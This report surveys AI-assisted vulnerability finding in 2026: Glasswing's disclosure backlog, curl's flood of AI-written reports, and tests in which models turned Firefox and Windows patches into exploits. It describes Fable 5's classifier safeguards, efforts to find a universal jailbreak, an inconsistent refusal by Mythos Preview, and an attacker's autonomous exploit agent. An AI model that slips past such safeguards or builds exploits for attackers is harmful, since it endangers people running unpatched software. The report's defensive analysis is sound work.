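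Sometimes a crude patch is still worth having. If attackers are already using a flaw, a company may prefer losing nicknames on its badges for a week to leaving its computers open to attack. An agent can write that kind of patch quickly, and the developers can restore the feature once they find the flaw's cause.

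## Project Glasswing: from findings to fixes

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected models with similar skills to spread soon, perhaps to people who would misuse them. It wanted the organisations that maintain important software to find and fix its flaws before that happened.

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also had access, bringing the total to about 50. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source groups and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The credits cover the cost of using the model, but not the time volunteers spend reading its reports.

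### What the partners found

Anthropic reported on May 22 that, after a month, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software, and that together they had found more than 10,000. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Outsiders could not check these totals, and Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

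Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites and applications, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Its account, *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), says the company searched more than fifty of its code repositories. Other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs, so some of the 2,000 could have been found without Mythos Preview. But the other models tended to stop after describing a flaw, while Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack and write code to prove that it worked. This matches Epoch AI's view that the model's clearest lead was in writing exploits.

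Cloudflare also let the model write patches, and a few of them fixed the original bug but broke something else. Some security teams Cloudflare had spoken to were trying to install every fix within two hours of a CVE's release. Cloudflare warned that a team whose tests take a day could meet that deadline only by skipping them, and that untested fixes can cause worse bugs than the ones they repair.

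Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox 150 are the best-documented success among the early users. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Both companies were fixing their own code, but Anthropic searched open-source software and had to rely on other people to fix it.

### The open-source scan, step by step

By May 22, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table follows the findings from the model's first report to a patch.

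| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings of any severity | 23,019 |
| Findings the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that reviewers had assessed | 1,752 |
| Those that reviewers found valid | 1,587 |
| Those that reviewers confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical bugs reported to maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Those that maintainers had patched | 75 |

The drop from 23,019 to 6,202 only removes findings that the model rated as less serious. The next drop reflects the reviewers' limited time, as they had assessed 28% of the 6,202. Six outside security firms did most of this work. They had to reproduce each bug and reassess its severity, then search for existing fixes and write a detailed report for each one they confirmed.

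Reviewers rejected 165 of the 1,752 findings. Another 493 were real but less serious than the model had rated them. The scan found a bug in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The bug would have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a website, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. wolfSSL's maintainers have patched it.

Anthropic estimated that the 6,202 findings would yield nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical bugs, because reviewers had confirmed 62.4% of those they assessed. This assumes that the unreviewed findings were as likely to be confirmed as the reviewed ones. If reviewers had started with the most convincing or most serious findings, the true number would be lower.

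Of the 530 reported bugs, 175 had skipped review, so not all of the 530 are among the 1,094. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and only the model had rated the severity of those bugs. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed high or critical bugs.

Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 bugs in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to the text that Coopersmith (2026) quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. About 70% of the reports had not been independently checked.

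### Why there were so few patches

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers were still within the 90 days that Anthropic's policy usually allowed. Some maintainers had probably released fixes without announcing them, and Anthropic could find those only by having Claude search for them. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

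Later figures make the first reason less convincing. By late August, at least 90 days had passed since each of the 1,596 bugs counted by May 22 was reported. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) showed 629 patches on November 2, including some for bugs reported after May. Even if all 629 had fixed bugs reported by May 22, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those bugs. This percentage is rough because Anthropic has since stopped counting some reports that turned out to be duplicates.

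Some evidence supports the second reason. By November, VulnCheck had counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, while the dashboard listed 230. VulnCheck searched advisories and changes to the Linux kernel as well as Anthropic's own records. However, its total may include research from outside the open-source scan.

Anthropic also said that a high or critical bug took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only bugs that have been patched, it understates how long patching takes. Suppose a project receives ten reports, fixes three after two weeks and still has the other seven open after ten weeks. The average would be two weeks, even though most of the bugs have already waited ten.

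### What outsiders could check

In June, Schneier objected to the missing details, found "something fishy about the data", and complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. Anthropic had defended the secrecy in its May update as a way to protect users who had not yet installed the patches. That justifies keeping individual flaws private, but a company could still publish better totals, such as how many bugs its partners had fixed.

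Anthropic did provide a partial check, a public ledger with a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from the finding's full description. Changing a single letter of the description would change the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the description. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company has not rewritten the finding. However, a hash cannot prove that the bug is real or serious, and most of the model's findings are not in the ledger.

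### VulnCheck's audit and the choice of denominator

Garrity's analysis for VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), examined the ledger in September. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger. Of those, 202 were listed as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2 as duplicates. Another 2,096 had been sent to maintainers but had no recorded fix, and 191 were apparently still waiting for Anthropic to send them.

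Anthropic's dashboard, however, put the number of patched bugs at 421. The share of flaws that maintainers had fixed therefore depends on which count of fixes and which total are used.

| Total | Using 202 fixes | Using 421 fixes |
|---|---|---|
| All 26,153 findings | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| The 2,736 findings in the ledger | 7.4% | 15.4% |
| The roughly 2,300 active reports sent to maintainers | 8.8% | 18.3% |

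Garrity emphasised the 0.8% figure, which is a fair measure of the whole programme's progress. It doesn't show how well maintainers respond, because nobody had told them about nine-tenths of the findings, many of which were also unconfirmed. A better measure of their response is the share of reports they received that led to fixes, ideally leaving out reports they had not yet had time to act on.

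VulnCheck sells data that companies use to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, so it has a commercial interest in showing that raw AI findings are not enough. But Garrity says AI tools are valuable for finding flaws, and the audit uses Anthropic's own figures, whose totals anyone can check.

The mismatch between the ledger's 202 fixed findings and the dashboard's 421 remains unresolved. Garrity suspected that an AI had helped to produce the ledger and that people had not reviewed it properly. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the ledger may mark a finding as fixed only once its details are public, while the dashboard also counts patches for findings that are still private. That would explain why Garrity could count the affected projects (113) for all 202 fixed findings, even though the ledger names a project only after the finding's disclosure period has ended.

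That would not explain everything. Anthropic said in May that it usually published details around 45 days after a patch. All 421 patches were older than that by November 2, yet only 217 findings were listed as fixed in the ledger. Garrity also found that Anthropic's separate lists of CVEs and advisories did not match the main ledger, so bookkeeping errors probably account for some of the difference.

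### The dispute over severity

Garrity also compared the severity ratings of findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers who trusted the model's ratings would therefore treat many moderate bugs as urgent.

The comparison is biased because maintainers mostly rated findings that the model already considered serious, although it had rated only 27% of all findings in the May scan high or critical. Mistakes in such a group will almost always be overestimates, so Garrity's figures don't show how often the model rated a serious bug too low. Still, a gap of 40 percentage points is large, and it matters because these are the bugs the model ranks first.

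Anthropic replies on its dashboard that projects have their own severity rules, which the model does not see when it rates a bug, so the same flaw may be critical in one project and low in another. Anthropic also reports much better agreement with the outside security firms, which gave exactly the same rating as the model in 88% of 1,868 cases.

That figure probably makes the model look better than it is. It covers only reviewed findings in the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting the most serious ones, so a bug that the firms downgraded is less likely to be there. Among the 1,868, the firms agreed that 96% of the bugs the model had rated high or critical belonged in those categories. The May results included bugs whether or not Anthropic had chosen to report them, and reviewers confirmed the high or critical rating for only 69% of the valid findings. Anthropic says that the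 firms take each project's rules into account. If so, the rules alone do not explain why the firms agree with the model so much more often than maintainers do.

### The backlog by November

The number of findings has grown much faster than the number of patches. The September column combines Garrity's ledger count with the dashboard's patch count.

| | May 22 | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
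| Findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, by the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used the ledger to argue that the programme had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. The dashboard, however, shows that maintainers patched 208 bugs in the same period. They have kept patching roughly 100 a month since May, but reports more than doubled between September and November, so the share of reported bugs with a patch fell from about 18% to 12%.

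The jump in duplicates, from 2 to well over 1,600, is evidence of poor sorting, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck had instead treated the jump as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back. Anthropic had already reported many of these duplicates, so some maintainers presumably had to work out that two reports described one bug. More than a fifth of the ledger's entries are now duplicates, and the 37,966 findings may contain others that nobody has noticed.

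There is better evidence that delay lets other people find the same flaws first. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier audit, VulnCheck described an OpenSSL bug that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Attackers could also have found these flaws during the delay.

By November, reviewers had assessed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic's confirmed findings include real bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that a project won't fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. So a maintainer could find far fewer than 94.2% of the reports useful. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

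There were 6,009 confirmed findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after an outside review. Some of the difference is duplicates and already known bugs, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are still waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. It had sent 3,225 other bugs directly to maintainers without the outside review.

At the present rate, reviewing the remaining findings would take more than two and a half years, even if the models found nothing new. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that its reviewers had assessed about 6,000 findings in six months, or about 1,000 a month. In November, more than 31,000 findings were still unreviewed.

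Anthropic's answer is OSS Scanner, a free service that sends its findings straight to projects that sign up, without human review. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), it is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. For a project with enough staff, this can work as well as accepting Anthropic's crashes in bulk did for Mozilla. But it moves triage from firms that Anthropic pays to maintainers who may be unpaid, without reducing the total amount of work. curl's maintainers have already rejected many of the reports they received.

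Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment on VulnCheck's criticisms when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) appeared.

### How long the head start lasted

The head start began before the public announcement, because many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. When it ends depends on which ability we measure it by.

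On June 9, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first generally available model in the same class as Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards strong enough for such a release.

The partners got Claude Mythos 5, while the public got Fable 5, the same model with added cybersecurity restrictions. Separate AI systems detect requests about hacking and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic reported that these safeguards stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on its hacking tests, although the tests did not include attempts to get around the safeguards. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the safeguards for any request, and found none. But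 AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

Cloudflare's experience suggests why Anthropic could not rely on the model's own refusals to block dangerous requests. Mythos Preview refused to search one project for vulnerabilities, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same.

In mid-June, the US government used export controls to block both new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Access began to return the next day, with a new safeguard against attempts to build exploits (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). For about two weeks, the suspension also kept defenders from using Mythos 5, the stronger of the two.

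Anthropic has since given more defenders some of the model's abilities. In August, it began using Mythos 5 to scan customers' code through Claude Security. Customers receive the results but cannot use the model directly (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). In October, Anthropic let security professionals apply for three levels of access. If the safeguards on the public models hold, approved defenders still have an advantage over attackers who use Anthropic's models.

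Other companies' models may have ended the head start in finding flaws much sooner. Cloudflare listed GPT-5.5 as generally available on May 18, less than six weeks after Glasswing began. It was weaker than Mythos Preview in XBOW's test, but an attacker can find some of the same bugs without the best model. The head start in building exploits probably lasted longer.

Either way, the head start was short compared with the time open-source repairs take. Less than three weeks before it released Fable 5, Anthropic knew of only 97 patches for flaws found in its scan. Two months could help an organisation like Mozilla a great deal, but maintainers of volunteer-run projects had not yet heard about many of the flaws in their software.

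## curl: what bug reports cost a small project

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet. Other programs do the same through its library, libcurl, which runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish developer who leads the project, puts the total at roughly thirty billion installations. In *30 years of Internet transfers with curl*, Stenberg also explains that no company owns curl and that it is not a legal entity. Its security team, which assesses every report of a suspected vulnerability, has seven members, according to a presentation by Stenberg (2026). Support contracts pay for some of the maintainers, including Stenberg, to work on curl full time.

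### The end of the bug bounty

In April 2019, curl began offering a bug bounty for real vulnerabilities, funded by an outside programme. People submitted reports through the website HackerOne, and Stenberg had counted 600 of them by September 2025. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability for years, but the share fell below 5% in 2025.

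Stenberg blamed much of the fall on "AI slop", meaning unchecked reports written by a model. In September 2025, he mentioned two reports in his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, whose demonstration code did not use curl. In one week that December, he counted twelve reports on HackerOne, and the team could not confirm any of them. Nine more arrived the next week, and one was real. He wrote that some of the others took a long time to disprove and that the longest report ran to 736 lines.

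curl's bug bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. At that average, a report with only a one-in-twenty chance of being right was worth about $57 to its sender, who could have a model write it in minutes. The bounty paid nothing to the maintainers who had to check the reports.

That autumn, curl also received very good reports from people who used AI with care, many of them from the researcher Joshua Rogers. By mid-October, the team had worked through 809 possible problems flagged by tools from two companies, ZeroPath and AISLE. Stenberg (2025) reported that about 15% of these, roughly 120, led to fixes. He wanted to keep working with the people behind both tools.

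curl ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, "in order not to drown", as Stenberg told etn.se. Stenberg also complained that reports by humans had got worse, and that many reporters argued hard for the seriousness of their finding but did nothing to help fix it. The team considered charging a small fee for each report. It decided against this because international payments would create more work and the fee might put off people with real findings.

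The team also moved its reporting to GitHub, the site that hosts curl's code, but soon regretted it. GitHub emailed the full text of private reports and gave the team no way to publish rejected reports. On March 1, the team returned to HackerOne but still offered no rewards.

### Better reports, and more of them

Stenberg (2026) notes in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl received fewer bug reports in February. In March the number began to rise well above the 2025 level, but this time most of the reports were good.

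| Period | Rate of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | less than half the 2025 rate | about 15% |
| 2025 | – | below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |

The team received twice as many reports, each about three times as likely to be right, so roughly six times as many described real vulnerabilities. In April, a report arrived every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg. On one day in May, the team received 18 reports, which Stenberg compared to two months' worth of reports two years earlier.

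Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who sent junk in the hope of money. But when a reader asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), said it had changed nothing and that "the tooling changed". In a poll, developers from more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, which curl's bounty can't explain. The poll was informal and came with no figures, so it does not show whether a project as large as Linux handles the load more easily.

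By autumn, Stenberg was arguing against people who wanted curl to ignore AI-assisted reports. The reports are usually accurate, and ignoring real flaws would leave users exposed. Stenberg no longer calls the reports slop. But they are still far too long, and models are still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

A correct report takes more work than a false one. The team can close a false report once they have disproved it, but if the flaw is real, someone has to judge how serious it is, write a patch, work out which version introduced it and write a public explanation. In late May, this work took up almost all of Stenberg's days, on top of a usual week of 50 hours. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) also worried about the rest of the team.

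A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic between servers, was more hopeful in a comment on *High-Quality Chaos*. Some of the bugs reported in HAProxy were more than ten years old, and the developer expected fewer reports once the project had cleared this backlog. In October, Stenberg saw no end to curl's backlog.

### What Mythos Preview found in curl

Stenberg accepted an offer to use Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation but never got access. Someone who already had access scanned curl instead and sent the team a report, which arrived on May 6. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and the report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

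The security team spent several hours on the five findings. Three were false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned. The team judged the fourth to be an ordinary bug. The fifth was a low-severity vulnerability. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model had not classed as vulnerabilities, and very few of these were false alarms.

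In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", but one scan of curl is weak evidence for that. Tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were already gone when Mythos Preview searched the code. A search by the security company Trail of Bits a month later, apparently with OpenAI's models, had a similar result. It produced 22 issues, of which the team had confirmed one as a vulnerability when Stenberg wrote about it on June 12.

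Few projects resemble curl, which is fairly small and which people have fuzzed and audited for years. Its developers have rewritten the average line about four times. Stenberg expects that any project that has not yet used AI tools will find a huge number of flaws when it does, with Mythos Preview or with other models. Mythos Preview found far more flaws in Firefox than in curl, though Firefox is also heavily tested, but Firefox is much larger.

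Curl had many more vulnerabilities than the scan reported, so the scan doesn't show that the code was almost free of flaws. By June 12, the team had eighteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, and only one came from the Mythos Preview report. Under curl's rules, a flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it is in a released version. The latest release was from April, so nearly all of the eighteen must have been in the code by the time of the scan.

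AISLE's work on curl has now led to 35 CVEs, more than anyone else's. In September, Anthropic's OSS Scanner found curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Stenberg thought a successful attack very unlikely because many conditions would have to hold at once. The team still brought the next release forward by two weeks, and Stenberg says it fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

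By late November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 in the project's whole history as of May. Almost all the recent ones were of low or medium severity, so the years of review seem to have removed most of the dangerous flaws. But many minor ones remained, and a single scan by a leading model found very few of them.

### Several reports of the same flaw

Many people now run similar models on curl's code, so the team often gets detailed reports of a flaw it already knows about. Finders can't see each other's reports while they are private, so they can't tell whether someone has already reported the same flaw. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, a guide for finders, Stenberg warns that a project may already have seen the same report seven times. Maintainers have to read each report until they recognise the flaw, and AI-written reports are often hundreds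 of lines long.

Fixes lead to more reports. As soon as curl announces a set of CVEs, researchers have their models search for similar mistakes and for gaps in the patches. Some of the resulting reports are useful, because first patches are often incomplete, but they arrive just after the team has finished a release.

Duplicate reports also suggest that attackers could find the same flaws. When OSS Scanner sent curl a large batch of findings in November, Stenberg thought other people would probably have found them if curl had not joined the service.

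### A month off and new rules

curl accepted no vulnerability reports from July 1 until August 3, except from paying customers. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, explained that the maintainers needed rest after four months of heavy pressure. They feared a flood when they reopened, but only seven reports came in the first week, and one was real, Stenberg wrote. Other projects had seen no such lull in July, so some finders may simply have searched elsewhere. By early September, curl had a long queue again, mostly from AISLE, according to Stenberg. Stenberg would be surprised if attackers had gained from the break, but admitted in August that it was too early to know.

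Since October 26, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, while reports of high and critical flaws stay private. More than 90% of recent reports were below high severity, so the change opens most of the work to outside help. It may also reduce duplicates, because finders can see what others have reported. But attackers can read about a flaw before users can install a release that fixes it. Stenberg considers this unfortunate but unavoidable, and limits public reporting to the less dangerous flaws for that reason.

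Under the current policy, reporters should also explain the problem briefly in their own words and not paste in long AI-written text. The team does not handle reports sent by email. It closes reports of low- and medium-severity flaws that affect only releases more than three years old.

The team has also become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Every curl CVE gives security teams around the world something to check and update, which wastes their time if the flaw could never cause harm in practice. But refusing a CVE can also take time. After the team classed one finding as an ordinary bug, the reporter appealed to MITRE, which asked the team for its reasons three times between February and June before agreeing with it.

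### Who does the checking

In his guide, Stenberg asks finders to include a reproducer, a script or program that triggers the flaw. If they don't, the maintainers have to write one, because they need to see the problem for themselves and will later need a test for the fix. If writing one takes two hours, a report a day would take the team 14 hours a week. Finders can now do this with much less work, since Stenberg says a model can often write a reproducer after "a prompt or two". Mozilla valued Anthropic's test cases for the same reason.

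Maintainers still have to do some of the checking when a bug report includes a reproducer, as the November batch from OSS Scanner showed. It contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers and, in many cases, patches.

| Team's verdict | Mythos Preview scan, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |
| Total claimed as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

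In November, 41 of the 45 reports described a real problem, but only five were vulnerabilities. The team had recently raised its standard for calling a bug a vulnerability, so it might have accepted more of them a year earlier. To apply that standard, it had to know what curl promises its users and how they use it. A reproducer would not have settled the three false positives in May, because it would only have shown curl behaving as documented. Following the fix proposed in one November report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Most of the other proposed patches needed more work, and eleven bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about the batch.

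Automatic checks help less with curl than with Firefox. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language such as Rust would have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026, or 17%. A sanitizer would probably not detect most of the others. For example, an extra dot at the end of an address could make curl accept a cookie meant for every website ending in "co.uk", which does not cause a crash.

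Anthropic pays to run OSS Scanner, but curl's maintainers assess what it finds. Stenberg would like the companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers. The July break did not apply to paying customers, which gave those companies a reason to buy a support contract, but none of them bought one.

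## From published patch to working exploit

Soon after curl publishes a fix, researchers have AI models look for gaps in it. Attackers can study the same fix to learn how to attack people who have not installed it yet. This used to take experts days or weeks, but AI models can now do much of it in hours.

### Why a fix gives away the flaw

A fix changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see where the fault was. Suppose an update adds a line that rejects pictures wider than 10,000 pixels. An attacker who reads that line can guess that wider pictures do something harmful in the old version and test the guess on an old copy.

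The comparison is easiest with open-source software, because the change appears in readable code, often next to a test that triggers the bug. Microsoft publishes Windows only as compiled processor instructions, without most of the names that help programmers understand code. Tools can reconstruct part of the original code, but understanding the result took specialists a long time.

Attackers who start from a patch also know there is a flaw to find, which they can't be sure of when they search for a zero-day. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, Google's threat analysts think attackers may therefore find it more efficient to use models on patched flaws, where the material to study is limited.

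AI-assisted searches are giving attackers more published fixes to work from. Suppose attackers can turn 1% of fixes into useful exploits (an invented figure). With 25 fixes a month, about as many as Firefox had in 2025, they get a new exploit every four months. With 400, close to Firefox's total for April 2026, they get four a month. Human experts would have had to guess which of the 400 were worth their time, but a model can try them all if someone pays for the computing.

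Each fix also removes a flaw from every computer that installs it, so more fixes make people who update quickly safer. But people who update slowly end up with more publicly known flaws on their computers.

### The earlier pace

WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in Citrix's networking products, appeared about two weeks after the fix. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. A company that installed every fix within a month would have patched most of those flaws before attackers exploited them.

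A newer Mandiant report, Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), puts the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, meaning that attacks came a week before the patch on average. The mean can be negative only if it includes zero-days, which attackers found without the help of a patch. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the mean is minus seven days, even though users had more than two weeks to fix the second flaw. Researchers therefore have to measure separately how fast attackers can turn a patch into an exploit.

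### Exploits from Firefox fixes

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how well six Claude models could turn patches into working exploits, using 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each fix, a model received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the repair. It had no internet access. The researchers also removed the tests Mozilla's developers had added with the fixes, since a test can show how to trigger a bug. So a project can't rely on leaving out such tests to keep its flaws secret.

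Each model had three attempts at each fix. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 fixes, the first after about 12 minutes. It then turned eight of them into working exploits, the first just under an hour from the start and the eighth after about 12 hours.

These times are for the fastest of the three attempts, and the researchers timed each flaw separately. To finish in 12 hours, an attacker would have to work on all the flaws at once, which takes more computing power but no more people.

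The researchers also gave three of the models 50 attempts at each proof of concept. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. An attacker needs just one success per flaw, so using a less reliable model mainly means paying for more attempts.

### Exploits from Windows fixes

The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, each of which could let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. The models received only what any attacker could have had on the day of the patch, including Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw, the old and new compiled versions, and a partial reconstruction of the code. They could test their work on a virtual machine running the vulnerable version. The researchers repeated each success on a fresh machine and had another model check it for cheating.

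Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, at a cost of about $2,200. It also built eight full exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. All the flaws were newer than the models' training data, so that data could not have included exploits for them.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those. The proofs of concept alone do not contradict the ratings, because many flaws that cause a crash are hard to exploit. But the model also built a full exploit for one flaw that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. A company that uses these ratings to decide which patches can wait may be taking more risk than it thinks.

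### What the publicly available models could do

Opus 4.8 was the best publicly available model in both tests. It came close to Mythos Preview on proofs of concept but was far behind on exploits.

| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, proofs of concept (of 18) | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox, exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Windows, proofs of concept (of 21) | 18 | 15 |
| Windows, full exploits | 8 | 0 |

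Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one Firefox exploit each, and the other two models built none. On Windows, Opus 4.8 produced most parts of an exploit in several attempts but could not combine them.

The researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The safeguards became more important the day after the study came out, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

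Safeguards of this kind matter less for open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers. Lee's experiment with published Firefox fixes had already shown that attackers might not need Anthropic's models. In November, Anyday Security, which sells exploits to defenders for testing, made a much larger claim. Its *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, produced at least a crash for more than 200 patched flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux. The median cost was about $25.

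Anyday Security tried "hundreds" of flaws but gives no exact number, so its success rate is unknown. The 200 also include an unstated number of cases where the model caused a crash but did not produce an exploit. The result is still good evidence that part of this work has become easy. Of the flaws for which the model built a working exploit, 80% had no public exploit it could have copied. Security teams often postpone a patch when nobody has published an exploit, and that is now a weaker reason to wait.

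### Hours against days

Mozilla's fixes appear in its public code before users can install them. For the fixes in Anthropic's test, the median delay was 19 days. If attackers had started when a typical fix appeared and worked as fast as Mythos Preview did, they would have had an exploit more than 18 days before users could install the fix. Users can do nothing about this part of the patch gap because the update is not yet available.

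Microsoft releases a Windows fix and the update containing it on the same day, so the gap is the time it takes to install the update. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for keeping companies' computers up to date, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of devices and does not force them to restart until day 11. Many companies take longer than Autopatch. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before Autopatch had offered the update to any device.

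The Firefox comparison is hypothetical because all 18 fixes had been public for at least 90 days before the test. The researchers also told the models which changes to study. An attacker who watches Mozilla's code would first have to pick out the security fixes from the ordinary changes.

An attacker would also need more than these exploits. The Firefox exploits worked on a test build of the engine alone, so a real attacker would still need to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits are useful only to someone who has already got into the computer. In both cases, the attacker must find victims, reach them and avoid detection. But there would be time for much of this. If the remaining steps took a week on top of the 12 hours, an attacker would still be ready 11 days before a typical Firefox release.

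### Attacks outside the laboratory

A case from February 2026 shows how quickly attackers can use a flaw that defenders' AI has found. Hacktron's AI research agent found a flaw in two BeyondTrust products that companies use to control computers remotely. Anyone who could reach a vulnerable system over the network could run commands on it without logging in. The flaw scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity, according to the security company Rapid7.

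BeyondTrust updated the systems it hosted for customers on February 2, four days before it announced the flaw. Customers who ran the software themselves stayed exposed until they installed the update by hand. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) gives the flaw as an example of AI finding a vulnerability that attackers want. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that one group exploited it within four days of the announcement and five more within seven. The attackers stole data and installed malicious software.

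These accounts contain no sign that the attackers used AI, and even before AI could help, people could exploit simple flaws within days. The case is better evidence for automatic updating, because the customers whose systems BeyondTrust updated had the fix before the announcement, while the others had at most four days to install it before the first attacks.

Attackers probably used AI against PaperCut, whose software manages printers. In late August, attackers exploited two of its flaws before the company had a fix. Once the flaws were public, the security company Huntress and other researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, a new campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations. Riley reports that GreyNoise, which monitors internet traffic for attacks, believes the attackers in this campaign relied on language models to build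 their exploits.

The clearest evidence of automation came in November, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google's analysts had found an attacker's server exposed to the internet. It held a system of AI agents called exploit_agent, which compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it, all without needing human approval. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind.

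The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed to be most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But the server held ordinary attack tools too, such as scripts for guessing passwords, so the stolen data does not prove that exploit_agent broke into anything. exploit_agent was labelled a "pilot" in a note in its settings (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Neither Markovic nor Riley gives its success rate or the time it took to turn a patch into an exploit. The discovery confirms that attackers are trying to automate the whole process, but not that they can do it as well as Mythos Preview did in the laboratory.

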